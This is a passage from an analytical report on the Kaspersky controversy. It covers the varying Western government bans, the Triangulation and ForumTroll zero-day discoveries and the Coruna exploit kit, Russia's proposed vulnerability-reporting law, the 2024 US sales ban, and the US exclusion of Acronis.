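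The study also included interviews with 60 people, mostly from Austrian businesses, who rated what they look for in a security product. Control over what data they share ranked second of twelve criteria, at 4.11 out of 5, while vendor transparency ranked eleventh, at 3.82. Their preference makes sense, because a setting that stops uploads protects them even if the vendor is lying.

### Same evidence, different decisions

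Other governments had much the same facts as Washington, and none had published proof that Kaspersky had spied on its customers, but their decisions about the company varied widely.

| Decision | What it did | Whose computers it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2017 | Advised against Russian antivirus software | Systems handling information classified SECRET or above |
| Netherlands, 2018 | Began a phase-out | Central government, with advice to vital services and defence contractors |
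| European Parliament, 2018 | Called for a ban, without legal force | EU institutions |
| Germany, 2022 | Warned against Kaspersky's antivirus products | Everyone |
| Britain, 2022 | Advised organisations to reconsider Russian technology | The wider public sector, critical infrastructure and likely Russian targets |
| Canada, 2023 | Banned Kaspersky's apps | Government mobile devices |
| Australia, 2025 | Banned Kaspersky's products | Federal government systems |
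| Ukraine, 2026 | Added Kaspersky to a list of banned software | Systems under state information-security rules |

The third column accounts for much of the disagreement. None of these governments defended using Kaspersky on systems that hold state secrets. They differed over ordinary offices and homes, where Russian spies have less to gain and the cost of switching may outweigh the benefit.

Britain's advice was the narrowest. In December 2017, Ciaran Martin, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, wrote to the country's most senior civil servants. As quoted by Solutions Review, he advised against choosing a Russian vendor where Russian access to the information would endanger national security. In practice, this meant systems classified SECRET and above. Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, saw "no compelling case" to go further and didn't want people "ripping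 out Kaspersky software at large". Criminals threatened most British organisations far more than the Russian state did.

The advice required little change within central government, which had almost no Kaspersky antivirus software installed, according to CyberScoop. The NCSC was also talking to Kaspersky about externally verifiable ways to stop British data from reaching the Russian state. The advice was limited, but it led Barclays, a bank whose customers had downloaded the software about 250,000 times since 2008, to stop offering it to new users.

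Days later Parkinson, the head of the Australian prime minister's department, asked other departments to review their software, starting with antivirus products and vendors from outside the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. He told them a product was unfit for purpose if they would be uncomfortable with the vendor's home country possibly seeing their information. Under this test, a vendor can be excluded for its capability and jurisdiction alone, even if it has a clean record.

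In May 2018, the Dutch government decided on similar grounds to phase out its use of Kaspersky's antivirus software. The Express Tribune's *Dutch government to phase out use of Kaspersky anti-virus software* reports that the justice minister, Ferdinand Grapperhaus, said there were no known concrete cases of misuse in the Netherlands but that misuse could not be ruled out. The decision covered only antivirus software. According to Telecompaper's *Dutch govt bans use of Kaspersky Lab products*, the government considered the American and British reasoning but did its own analysis. In his letter to parliament, Grapperhaus left room for a new decision if circumstances changed.

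A month later, a European Parliament resolution on cyber defence went much further and named Kaspersky as an example of software "confirmed" to be malicious. Unlike the careful Dutch argument about risk, this was a claim about conduct, and the Parliament had no published evidence for it. In 2019 the European Commission told a member of the Parliament that it had no evidence of problems with Kaspersky's products. The resolution is therefore poor support for the case against the company.

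### After the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led Levy to widen his advice, though it produced no new evidence about Kaspersky. ACCA's *Use of Russian technology products and services* reprints the updated version from that March. It asked the rest of the public sector, providers of critical infrastructure, organisations helping Ukraine and anyone whose work might provoke Russian retaliation to reconsider their use of Russian technology. Britain had no evidence that Russia intended to misuse Russian companies' products, but Levy wrote that "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" and that pressure on those companies to help the FSB might grow in wartime.

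That saying is only partly right, because finding nothing is some evidence that nothing is there when a search would probably have found it. But Levy was worried about what Russia might do next, and a clean peacetime record offered limited reassurance about that. He also sensibly told organisations to consider staff in Russia who work for non-Russian companies, whom most of the debate about Kaspersky had overlooked.

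Levy still thought home users could safely keep the software. He warned organisations that replacing it hastily might cause the damage they feared. Germany's BSI had issued a much broader warning earlier that month, and Italy had told its public authorities to replace antivirus software linked to Russia, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Cyber Agency Warns Organizations About Use of Russian Computer Technology* (2022).

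Kaspersky called the German warning political and pointed to its Swiss data centres and independent code audits. The criticism has some merit, because the BSI had not identified a technical flaw and the software's access to customers' computers was not new. The agency answered that possible Russian state influence over a program with such deep access is itself a security concern. This is partly convincing, since the war made an order from Moscow more likely even though the code had not changed.

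Kaspersky challenged the warning in court and lost twice in April 2022. An administrative court in Cologne reasoned that antivirus software always has access that would normally count as a security flaw, and that people install it only because they trust the maker, so the access becomes a flaw once that trust is gone. The judges also thought that programmers in Russia might be able to reach the data in Switzerland, and that frequent updates made it practically impossible to check the code constantly. An appeals court in Münster upheld the decision. The rulings come very close to treating a vendor's capability as enough to justify a warning, with trust depending on the vendor's home country. That leaves Kaspersky little to gain from opening more transparency centres.

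The German and British agencies disagreed most clearly about households. Britain argued that Russia has no reason to target most people. The best reply is that a malicious update could reach every customer at once, harming people who were not targets. Levy's advice still seems reasonable for a single household. The German warning is easier to defend for companies, because a national agency has to consider thousands of them failing on the same day.

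Later decisions mostly concerned governments' own equipment. Canada banned Kaspersky's apps from government mobile devices in 2023, but said it had no evidence that government information had been compromised. Australia let each department decide in 2017, then in 2025 ordered Kaspersky's products off federal systems because of the risk of espionage, sabotage and foreign interference.

Ukraine has the strongest reason to distrust a Russian vendor. In June 2026, its communications security service expanded its list of banned software and network equipment from 40 entries to 416, according to InternetUA (2026). The new entries include Kaspersky, Dr.Web (another Russian antivirus program) and the business software 1C. The service compiled the list from existing sanctions, so Kaspersky's inclusion does not reflect a new finding about the company.

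Together, these decisions are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Parkinson's letter cited the American ban and the British advice, and the Dutch studied both before deciding. Some of these governments may also have seen the same classified American material. Their agreement is good evidence that Russian jurisdiction worries security agencies, but it adds little to the evidence that Kaspersky ever spied for Moscow.

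### Where Kaspersky sells in 2026

Kaspersky says it operates in more than 200 countries and territories. It still has transparency centres in Rome and Utrecht, although the Italian and Dutch governments moved away from its antivirus software. Private customers in both countries can still buy the software. Other centres are in Riyadh, Istanbul, Kigali, Seoul and Bogota. The company has also trained government cybersecurity staff in Vietnam, India, Indonesia and Thailand, and publishes testimonials from their agencies.

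Kaspersky may next have hardware built abroad. It started making devices after Western suppliers left Russia, and in June 2026 it was negotiating with manufacturers in India and Saudi Arabia to build equipment that runs its software, CNews (2026) reported. Having partners make the devices would avoid customs procedures, and production in India would also help Kaspersky sell in South-East Asia. The negotiations were still under way, although the article's headline said production was starting.

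## Attacks Kaspersky uncovered after the ban, 2018 to 2026

Kaspersky kept reporting serious flaws to American companies after the US government banned its software from federal computers. Kaspersky says that by December 2023 its researchers had found and reported more than thirty zero-days in Adobe, Apple, Google and Microsoft products. It didn't say how many of these came after the ban. Still, its handling of such flaws is the closest public evidence of what it might do with flaws that an AI model finds.

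### Infected iPhones in the office

In early 2023, Kaspersky's staff noticed suspicious traffic from several iPhones on the company's Wi-Fi network for mobile devices. The company later said that once staff saw a pattern in the connections, they went around the office collecting their colleagues' phones.

Nobody can inspect a modern iPhone from the inside, so the researchers made backups and used a forensic program to arrange the files and records in them into a timeline. The best clue was a line showing that mobile data had been used by BackupAgent, an obsolete Apple program that a phone shouldn't normally run. Kaspersky Lab published these findings on 1 June 2023 under the name Operation Triangulation, with instructions for checking other phones.

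The spyware sent its operators microphone recordings, photos from messaging apps and the phone's location. It did not survive a restart, but the attackers could infect the phone again. They blocked updates to iOS, the iPhone's operating system. The oldest traces dated from 2019. Eugene Kaspersky said the attackers had infected several dozen phones belonging to top and middle managers, though the company didn't think it was the main target.

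### Four zero-days and a hidden hardware feature

Kaspersky's researchers presented the full attack at a hacker congress in Hamburg that December and called it the most sophisticated they had seen. It began with an iMessage carrying a malicious PDF, which the phone processed without alerting its owner. The attackers used four zero-days, listed here by CVE number.

| Flaw | Where it was | What it gave the attackers |
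|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-41990 | An undocumented Apple instruction for TrueType fonts | A way to run their first code when the phone opened the attachment |
| CVE-2023-32434 | The part of the kernel (the core of the operating system) that maps memory | Access to all of the phone's physical memory |
| CVE-2023-38606 | Hardware registers on Apple's chips | A way past the hardware protection around sensitive kernel memory |
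| CVE-2023-32435 | The Safari browser's engine | A way to run code from a web page, which led to the spyware |

The font flaw let the attackers start an exploit of about 11,000 lines, which used the second and third flaws to take over the phone. They could then have installed the spyware directly, but they erased traces of the break-in and opened an invisible Safari window. A web page checked that the phone belonged to an intended victim, then used the Safari flaw to start another kernel exploit. It used the same two kernel flaws with largely different code, and loaded the spyware.

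The third flaw let the attackers bypass a protection in recent iPhones that guards parts of kernel memory even from an intruder who can write to the rest. Software controls a chip through small storage locations called hardware registers. The attackers sent a set of these registers the data they wanted to write, its destination and a short code calculated from the data, and the chip then wrote the data straight into the protected memory.

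Apple's own software does not appear to use these registers. Boris Larin, one of the Kaspersky researchers, searched Apple's firmware and published source code and found no mention of them. Their addresses were close to those of the graphics coprocessor, and the coprocessor crashed when he tried to access the registers, which confirmed the connection. Hector Martin, a hardware hacker, later found that the short code was an error-correcting code, which suggested that Apple's engineers had built the feature to debug the chip's cache.

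Nobody has explained publicly how the attackers learned to use the feature. They might have found it by experiment, but they would have had to guess that it existed, where its registers were and in what order to use them. Larin thought Apple might have revealed the details by mistake in an earlier release. Someone could also have stolen internal documents, or an insider could have helped.

Kaspersky reported the flaws to Apple. Apple fixed the memory-mapping flaw on 21 June (*About the security content of iOS 16.5.1 and iPadOS 16.5.1*, 2023). It patched the Safari flaw in the same round of fixes, according to Help Net Security's *Apple fixes zero-day vulnerabilities used to covertly deliver spyware (CVE-2023-32435)*. Apple blocked access to the hardware registers on 24 July (*About the security content of iOS 16.6 and iPadOS 16.6*, 2023). Kaspersky confirmed in a press release that Apple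 also fixed the font flaw.

Apple credited Kaspersky's researchers by name in both notices. This is better evidence than Kaspersky's own account, because Apple had no obvious reason to flatter the company. The researchers also waited five months after the July fix to publish the full details.

### The FSB's accusation on the same day

On 1 June 2023, the day Kaspersky announced the infections, the FSB accused American intelligence of hacking several thousand iPhones in Russia, including some with SIM cards registered to foreign embassies. Interfax's *Russia's FSB says it uncovered U.S. security services' operation involving Apple devices* quotes the agency as saying that the malware used vulnerabilities "set by the manufacturer" and that Apple cooperated closely with the NSA. Apple replied that it had "never worked with any government to insert a backdoor into any Apple product". The NSA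 declined to comment. *Russia says US hacked thousands of Apple phones in spy plot* (Faulconbridge, 2023) reports that the FSB gave no evidence that Apple had even known about the spying. The hidden hardware feature, which Kaspersky described only in December, is consistent with inside help but doesn't prove it.

Kaspersky did not endorse the accusation. Its researcher Igor Kuznetsov told Reuters that "it's very hard to attribute anything to anyone". A spokeswoman said the company couldn't verify that the two reports concerned the same attack. An hour later she pointed out that Russia's computer security agency had publicly matched the technical traces in both, according to The Record's *Russia accuses US of hacking thousands of Apple devices to spy* (2023).

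It is unclear whether Kaspersky had been working with the FSB all along. Kuznetsov said the company had found the suspicious traffic independently around the start of the year and sent its findings to Russia's computer emergency response team only earlier that Thursday. If so, the FSB announced the results of its own investigation within hours. Kaspersky's report listed 15 web domains that the malware contacted, and an agency with records of Russian internet traffic could have searched for them quickly. But the FSB would also have had to trace embassy SIM cards and agree on a statement with the Federal Guard Service, its partner in the investigation. It seems more likely that the FSB was already investigating, either because it had found infected phones itself or because someone at Kaspersky had told it earlier. The shared date suggests some coordination, though this could have been innocent,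 such as a victim and a national agency agreeing on when to publish.

What the agency received matters more, because a list of domains helps a government find infected phones, while a working exploit would let it infect phones itself. Two of the flaws had no public fix on 1 June, so the exploit would have been very valuable to the FSB. Neither Reuters nor The Record reported that Kaspersky had handed over the exploit.

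There is also some evidence that Kaspersky reported to Apple before it reported to the Russian response team. Kaspersky wrote in 2026 that a test version of iOS 16.5 had blocked the kernel exploit after the company's report. Apple must therefore have had some of the details before it finished iOS 16.5, the release before its official June fix. This makes that order probable, although a dated copy of Kaspersky's first message would be much better proof.

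### Operation ForumTroll

In mid-March 2025, after the United States had banned sales of Kaspersky's software altogether, the company detected a wave of infections in Russia. The victims worked in the media, education and government. They had received emails that appeared to be from the organisers of the Primakov Readings, a forum for academics and other experts. Each email contained a personal link that soon expired. Anyone who opened the link in Google's Chrome browser was infected without doing anything else.

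The attackers had found a way to escape the sandbox in which Chrome runs web pages. As Kaspersky's *Operation ForumTroll* (2025) explains, the cause was a logical error at the boundary between the sandbox and Windows, and the exploit bypassed the sandbox's protection without doing anything obviously malicious. Kaspersky reported the flaw, CVE-2025-2783, on 20 March, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Patches First Chrome Zero-Day Vulnerability of the Year* (2025). Google fixed it five days later and thanked the company. Kaspersky withheld the technical details until most users had installed the update.

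The attackers needed another exploit to run their code inside the browser, but Kaspersky never obtained it. The researchers would have had to wait for a new wave of attacks to get it, leaving users at risk, and fixing the sandbox flaw was enough to break the whole attack. A company that collected exploits for a spy agency would have had a good reason to wait. Kaspersky's decision not to wait counts modestly in its favour, though its own customers were presumably among the people at risk.

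Kaspersky first concluded that a state-sponsored group was responsible. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chrome Zero-Day Actively Exploited in Attacks by Mem3nt0 mori* reports that Kaspersky later linked the attacks to Dante, commercial spyware made by Memento Labs, an Italian company formerly called Hacking Team. Both conclusions can be true because a state can buy spyware, but knowing that Memento Labs made Dante does not show which customer used it.

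Both operations hit Russian targets, so Kaspersky's interests and the Russian government's mostly coincided. The FSB would have wanted Apple and Google to fix flaws that foreign spies were using against Russian officials. A zero-day that Russian hackers were using against Western governments would be a much harder test of the company's independence.

### The Triangulation exploit comes back

Kaspersky's most important finding of 2026 concerned Coruna, a kit for hacking iPhones that Google and the security company iVerify described on 4 March. The kit targets 23 iOS vulnerabilities, according to SecurityWeek's *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Likely an Update to Operation Triangulation*. Google first found a surveillance company's customer using it. Other attackers later used it against visitors to websites in Ukraine, and criminals used it for profit in China.

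Coruna exploited two flaws also used in Triangulation, one in memory mapping and the other in hardware registers. This overlap alone was weak evidence of a common author, since the details had long been public and other researchers had written their own exploits. But some of the links that distributed Coruna still worked, so Kaspersky's analysts downloaded the kit, decrypted it and compared the code. Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026) concludes that one of the kit's five kernel exploits was an updated version of the 2023 Triangulation exploit. The other four used the same underlying framework, and the developers had written two of them after Kaspersky exposed Triangulation. In its press release, Kaspersky (2026) said it was confident that the kernel exploits in both operations had the same author.

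Checks added to the old exploit support this. They looked for iOS 17.2 and for processors that Apple released in autumn 2023, even though Apple had already fixed the flaws the exploit relied on. According to Kaspersky, the developers added the checks to the shared source code because their newer exploits needed them, and the checks appeared in the old exploit when the developers rebuilt it.

If Kaspersky's analysis is right, the version of the Triangulation exploit used in Ukraine is unlikely to have leaked from its offices. Kaspersky had captured the exploit in 2023, but whoever updated it had the original source code, which Kaspersky wouldn't have got from the captured copy. Kaspersky is not neutral on this question, but Google and iVerify have also studied the kit and could check the comparison.

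Coruna also shows why it matters whether a company reports a flaw. Tools built for espionage reached criminals within three years, and by then this exploit could harm only people who hadn't updated their phones.

### What Russia requires of people who find flaws

Russia has been trying since 2022 to write rules for "white hat" hackers, people who look for vulnerabilities to get them fixed. The latest version would require them to report every flaw to the state, but the government was still reworking the rules in June 2026, according to RIA Novosti. Until the rules become law, Kaspersky's main obligation is the general duty to assist the FSB on request.

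In October 2024 the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, gave initial approval to a milder first bill that would have let testers examine software without its developer's consent. It would also have barred them from passing on information about the flaws they found, according to a Russian news report from that month. The Duma rejected the bill in July 2025 because it ignored the special needs of government and critical infrastructure networks. Individual researchers still risked prosecution for unauthorised access to computers, while established security companies could do limited vulnerability research, according to a summary on Slashdot.

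By October 2025 lawmakers were working on a much tougher version. No official draft was available, so Cimpanu (2025), in *Russian bill would require researchers to report bugs to the FSB*, summarised it from an article in the Russian business magazine RBC. Anyone who found a vulnerability would have to report it both to the software's maker or the network's owner and to a system controlled by three agencies: the FSB; the National Coordination Center for Computer Incidents, which operates under the FSB; and FSTEC, a military agency that oversees cryptography and export controls. The duty would cover security companies, bounty hunters and hobbyists, wherever and however they found the flaw.

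The bill would give legal protection to researchers who follow the official rules and subject those who don't to criminal charges. According to Red Hot Cyber, it would amend Article 274 of the criminal code to outlaw the "illegal transfer of vulnerabilities", meaning any transfer that breaks those rules. Researchers would also have to register under their real names, and many objected that a leak of the register could expose them to kidnapping by criminals or arrest abroad.

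At present, the FSB has to know or suspect that Kaspersky has found a flaw before it can ask for the details. Under the bill, Kaspersky would have to report every flaw it found to the state, including flaws in American products. Even an honest company could not lawfully avoid this while staying in Russia.

China has had a similar rule since 2021, with a 48-hour deadline. If Kaspersky had worked under that deadline, the authorities would have known about the March 2025 Chrome flaw for about three days before Google fixed it, and about some of the Triangulation flaws for much longer. Cimpanu wrote that Chinese state hackers have used far more zero-days since the rule took effect. Critics of the rule had feared such an increase, though it could have other causes.

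### How much the reported flaws prove

Apple and Google have confirmed that Kaspersky reported valuable flaws to them. Nobody outside the company knows how many others it may have kept to itself. A company could also give an exploit to a government agency such as the FSB a few days before reporting the flaw to Apple, and Apple would still credit it for the report.

Outsiders could look for indirect signs of a leak. It would be strong evidence if Russian state hackers repeatedly started using flaws shortly before Kaspersky reported them. Apple, Google and Microsoft have the dates of Kaspersky's reports and often learn when attacks began, so they are well placed to check. But a careful agency could make this pattern harder to detect by saving a flaw for a few targets, or by using it only after the fix, against people who hadn't updated.

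Western governments keep software flaws secret too. The Stack's *Kaspersky burns 11,000 line NSA exploit* notes that Britain's GCHQ has publicly explained when and why it withholds flaws from the software's maker. Russia's agencies have the same incentive, and they have stronger legal means to compel a company in Moscow than one in London or California.

The bigger problem with using this record to predict what Kaspersky would do with an AI model is that attackers were already using all of the thirty-odd zero-days when the company found them. Staying silent would have left Kaspersky's customers exposed, and reporting the flaws brought publicity. An AI vulnerability tool mostly finds flaws that nobody is using yet. Keeping such a flaw secret does customers no immediate harm, and a spy agency would value the flaw more because rival agencies might not know about it. The tool could also find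 far more than thirty flaws, which would make it easier for a company to hide a few.

Kaspersky's record is therefore moderately good evidence that its managers don't routinely hoard exploits for the Russian state, but weak evidence about how they would respond to an order from it. The Triangulation case counts against the company on the risk of a break-in, because the attackers could listen through managers' phones, possibly for years, before anyone noticed. Managers who discussed an unfixed flaw near one of those phones could have revealed it to the attackers without knowing.

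## The 2024 US sales ban and the similar case against Acronis

In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software and other security products to anyone in the United States. The 2017 directive and the law that followed it had covered only the government's computers. The 2024 ban also took the choice away from households and businesses, some of which had bought from Kaspersky despite knowing where it was based.

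The decision, known as the Final Determination, was the first of its kind. Its legal basis is Executive Order 13873, which lets the department prohibit technology deals that involve a company subject to a "foreign adversary" and pose an "undue or unacceptable" risk to national security. Russia is on the department's list of adversaries. The department doesn't have to show that the company has done anything wrong.

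### How the department reached its decision

The Justice Department asked for the review on 25 August 2021, six months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the war didn't start the case, though it may have affected the result. The later dates come from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Officials sent Kaspersky a subpoena in May 2022 and met the company that July and September. In October 2023 they told it that they had provisionally decided to ban its software. Kaspersky briefed them in December, sent a written reply on 3 January 2024 and answered further questions on 12 January. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo signed the ban on 14 June, and her department announced it on 20 June.

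This procedure was fairer than the one in 2017, when DHS let the company respond only after issuing its directive. Kaspersky saw the case against it eight months before the final decision and had three months to reply. The bureau complained that the reply contained arguments but no new material evidence. New evidence probably would not have helped, though, because the main charge, that Russian law applies to the company, was true.

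The bureau said it had reviewed Kaspersky's own documents, unclassified information from other agencies and public sources. The 2024 ban therefore seems to depend much less on secret evidence than DHS's case did in 2017, when the department also pointed to classified information. The ban's published text does not describe Kaspersky spying on a customer. However, the bureau's detailed answers to the company's arguments are in an appendix that is confidential because it contains business information.

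### Three findings and the offers that failed

The bureau's first finding, and the best supported of the three, was that Russia has jurisdiction over Kaspersky. The company designs and develops much of its software in Russia, and a Russian firm, AO Kaspersky Lab, holds the rights to it. The American subsidiary belonged to Kaspersky Labs Limited, the British holding company that Eugene Kaspersky had pointed to in 2015 when he answered claims about his ties to Russia. The bureau noted that this holding company has its headquarters in Moscow. It cited the 2017 report by Peter Maggs for the duty to help the FSB, and Kaspersky's own expert had agreed with Maggs on that point.

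The second finding was that Russia could use the software to collect sensitive data about Americans. To rebut Kaspersky's assurance that it doesn't link data to individuals, the bureau also cited a phone app that can find a lost device and operate its camera, but this useful feature is weak evidence about Kaspersky in particular. The bureau made a stronger point about "white-labelled" products, which contain Kaspersky's code but carry another company's name. Their buyers may not know that they are trusting Kaspersky, so nobody can say that they accepted the risk. DHS had exempted such embedded code in 2017, but the Commerce Department banned it.

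The third finding was that Kaspersky, or the Russian government acting through it, could install malware on customers' computers or hold back updates from some of them.

Kaspersky proposed measures to deal with each of these risks, and the bureau rejected them all.

| Risk | What Kaspersky offered | Why the bureau rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Russian jurisdiction | Two measures, generally changes to its US operations and staffing | Employees in Russia would still have had remote access |
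| Access to customers' data | Several technical and operational measures | None was "completely effective", and engineers could still build flaws into the source code, mostly outside the United States |
| Malware and withheld updates | More technical and operational measures, in addition to existing safeguards | They didn't address withheld signatures or the misuse of kernel-level access |

The first rejection is sound, because new American staff would protect customers from an FSB order no better than the Swiss servers did. The bureau wrote that such changes would do little "without severing" the ties between Kaspersky's American and foreign operations. This suggests a real separation might have helped, although an independent American business would still have needed Kaspersky's code and signatures, which came largely from Russia.

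The second is weaker. The published sentence sets a standard that no vendor could meet, because no measure makes a security product completely safe. The test in the executive order is whether a risk is undue or unacceptable, not whether it is zero. The bureau may have applied a more reasonable test in the confidential appendix.

In its published text on the third rejection, the bureau doesn't explain why no form of independent distribution could be good enough. If an independent distributor sent every American customer the same signatures at the same time, Kaspersky would find it much harder to withhold them from selected customers. This would reduce one of the risks that the bureau named, though it wouldn't help if Kaspersky withheld a signature from everyone or misused the access that its program already had.

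### Safer customers and a less safe country

Before listing its findings, the bureau accepted that Kaspersky's products might protect their users well, but wrote that this "does not necessarily, in the aggregate, increase national security". Its concern was whether Russia could use the products strategically to harm the United States.

If Kaspersky's scanner stops slightly more ordinary malware than its replacement would, most customers are better off with Kaspersky on most days. But the Russian government could leave nearly everyone alone for years, then use its access against a few important targets, or against a great many computers during a crisis. A customer choosing a scanner has little reason to consider that harm, because most of it would fall on other people.

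This is the best answer to the objection that private buyers should be free to accept the risk themselves. It applies most strongly to power companies, hospitals and defence contractors. A narrower ban could have covered those and left households alone, much as British officials had advised. But the Maryland case is a strong argument for covering households too, because no rule about government offices or critical infrastructure would have covered a home computer.

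The argument still depends on weighing the protection customers lose against the harm the country avoids, and the bureau published no estimate of either. It gave worldwide figures of more than 400 million users and 270,000 corporate clients, but no number for the United States. ODNI wrote in 2023 only that the customers included an "unspecified number" of American critical infrastructure organisations. The ban may well have been right anyway, since an attack through security software could be very damaging, but the missing figures would have helped readers judge whether banning sales to everyone was much better than a narrower measure.

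### What a scanner learns about other companies' flaws

Kaspersky had described several safeguards against the insertion of malicious code into its updates. The bureau replied that the company "does not have to affirmatively inject malware through its own code" to help Russian hackers, because its knowledge of vulnerabilities could be enough.

The process would begin when analysts, doing their normal work, find that a sample from a customer's computer exploits a flaw unknown to the maker of the affected program. KSN also collects information on the programs that customers have installed, so Kaspersky can look up which other computers have the same flaw. If someone gave Russian hackers the details of the flaw and the list of computers, the hackers could use the flaw to break in. Kaspersky's program would work as designed throughout, and a code review at a transparency centre would find nothing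 wrong.

Kaspersky knew about the zero-days it reported to Apple, Google and others before a fix was available, which confirms the first half of this. The second half depends on how well KSN's records identify a device. Kaspersky says it doesn't link data to named individuals, but that offers little reassurance, because a hacker can attack a computer at a known internet address without knowing who owns it.

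The bureau gave no example of Kaspersky passing on a flaw in this way, so its point was only about capability.

### What the ban stopped and what it allowed

From 20 July 2024, Kaspersky could not make new agreements with American customers for the banned products. From 29 September, it could no longer send them signatures or software updates, or operate KSN on their computers. The ban on reselling the software or using it inside other companies' products took effect the same day. Anyone who breaks the ban faces civil penalties, and criminal ones if they do so wilfully.

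Existing customers could legally keep using the software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024), the press release that accompanied the decision, strongly encouraged them to switch quickly because they would bear all the risks of staying. Antivirus software soon becomes less effective without new signatures. The bureau had warned that Kaspersky might leave customers exposed by withholding updates, and from late September the ban itself cut off updates for anyone who stayed. The government did give about three months' notice, which a hostile vendor would not, but people who missed the news were left with a program that had deep access to their computers and protected them less each week.

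Kaspersky promised to "pursue all legally available options" to keep its American business, according to TAG24's *US bans Russia's Kaspersky antivirus software over "national security risk"*. It also pointed to its research on hackers who had targeted American interests. In its statement, reported by Fortune (2024), it said the government had relied on the "geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns" instead of independently verifying whether there was a risk. "Theoretical" fairly describes evidence about what a product could do, but the objection doesn't rebut the ban, because the executive order allows the department to act on such evidence.

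The bureau also let Kaspersky go on selling threat intelligence, security training and consulting, as long as they are purely informational or educational. DHS had made a similar exception in 2017, before Congress removed it for federal agencies. An American bank that buys Kaspersky's reports on hackers still has to consider whether they are accurate and complete, but it can compare them with reports from other companies.

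### Claims that Kaspersky actually helped Russian spies

The most serious official claim about Kaspersky's conduct is still ODNI's unsupported allegation that former Russian intelligence officers at the company share client data with serving officers. ODNI's Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center made the allegation in a one-page assessment dated September 2023, which counted the founder and several executives among the former officers. If the allegation is true, Kaspersky was a willing conduit, and it hardly matters what Russian law might compel the company to do.

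The only employee the page singles out is the founder, whom it identifies by his position. It includes no example of a customer whose data went to Russia, no date for when this happened and no explanation of how the agencies found out. It also omits the analysts' level of confidence, so a reader can't tell whether they had an intercepted message or an inference from several people's careers.

The center wrote on the page that Kaspersky's products send "all client data" through the company's cloud network or through internet providers in Russia. Public information shows that this is an overstatement, since customers can turn KSN off or buy the private version. This error doesn't disprove an allegation based on secret sources, but it is a reason not to accept the rest of the page on trust.

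The Commerce Department gave Kaspersky its provisional decision a few weeks after the date on the assessment but didn't repeat the allegation in the published Final Determination. The omission may mean very little, because the department could ban the software without proving that anyone had shared data, and lawyers often leave out a claim they don't need, especially one that would be hard to defend in public.

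On the same day, the department also put three Kaspersky companies on the Entity List, which restricts what they may receive from the United States without a licence. They were AO Kaspersky Lab and OOO Kaspersky Group in Russia, and Kaspersky Labs Limited in Britain. Nixon Peabody's *Final Determination Prohibiting Russian Kaspersky Software* (2024) says the listings were due to take effect on 24 June. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it listed the companies because they had furthered Moscow's aims in cyber intelligence through "cooperation with Russian military and intelligence authorities".

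That claim is about conduct, but it is vague. It could refer to the work on criminal cases that Kaspersky acknowledges, or to something much worse, such as handing over customers' files. Officials can add a company to the list if they have "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it has acted against American interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. They must therefore have had some facts in mind, but the press release doesn't give them. A committee drawn from several departments makes these decisions, so the listing shows that those departments found the case persuasive, but outsiders can learn almost nothing from it about why.

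The next day the US Treasury Department sanctioned twelve senior people at AO Kaspersky Lab (*Treasury Sanctions Kaspersky Lab Leadership in Response to Continued Cybersecurity Risks*). *US imposes sanctions on leadership of Russian company Kaspersky Lab* (Pavliuk and Protz, 2024) names four board members among them: Andrei Tikhonov, Danil Borshchev, Andrei Efremov and Igor Chekunov. The legal ground was that they operated in the technology sector of the Russian economy, according to the US State Department's *Designating Kaspersky Lab Leadership in Response to Continued Cybersecurity Risks* (2024). Any executive of a Russian software company would meet that description, so the sanctions are not evidence that these twelve people worked with spies.

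The Treasury left Eugene Kaspersky off its sanctions list, which seems odd given ODNI's claim that he was one of the former officers involved. One likely reason is that American sanctions on a majority owner normally extend to the company, so listing him would have blocked the whole company, including the services that the Commerce Department had just exempted. His absence from the list is therefore poor evidence that officials thought him innocent.

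Kaspersky (2024) called the allegations "pure speculation" and said that none of the twelve executives had ties to Russian military or intelligence authorities. It also said that neither the company nor its managers had "any ties to any government", whereas in 2017 it had denied only "inappropriate" ties. The newer claim is too broad to be true, because the company has worked for the FSB on criminal cases and needs FSB licences. The denial about the executives is more specific and may be accurate, but neither side has published anything that would let a reader check it.

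### Acronis, a company that left Russia

Kaspersky told US courts in 2018 that Congress could have offered to lift the ban if the company stopped operating in Russia. The Acronis case suggests that leaving Russia might not have been enough.

Acronis is a backup and security software company headquartered in Switzerland. It began in 2001 as a division of SWsoft, a company founded by graduates of a Moscow physics institute, according to The Moscow Times' *США запретили госведомствам использовать софт Acronis* (2026). Acronis has since made, at least formally, most of the changes a critic of Kaspersky could ask for. CNews reports that it left Russia in early 2022, that the Swedish investment fund EQT X later bought it, and that its founder has given up his Russian name.

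The US government excluded Acronis anyway, using the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In its lawsuit, Kaspersky had asked why Congress singled it out instead of writing a general rule, and this law is close to a general rule. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains how the law works. Anyone inside or outside the government can refer a supplier to a council of federal agencies. The council reviews public and non-public information and may recommend a ban. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for the military, and ODNI for the intelligence agencies.

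Acronis became the first target of such an order. ODNI told the intelligence agencies to stop buying its products and remove them from their systems, including those that hold the most closely guarded intelligence. The order took effect on 11 July 2025 and has no end date, according to the public listing reproduced in Crowell's *Off the Supply Chain*. ODNI did not post it until 15 September. According to Mondaq's copy of the same article, the basis for the order was in a notice sent to Acronis, so the company could learn something of the case against it but its other customers could not. Affected companies have 60 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit, which ruled against Kaspersky in 2018, according to Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025).

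DHS followed with an order for civilian agencies, dated 31 July 2026. The same day, Intelligence Online's *L'entreprise suisse de cybersécurité Acronis souhaite renouer avec Washington* (2026) reported that Acronis had hired a lobbying firm, hoping to win new business from American agencies.

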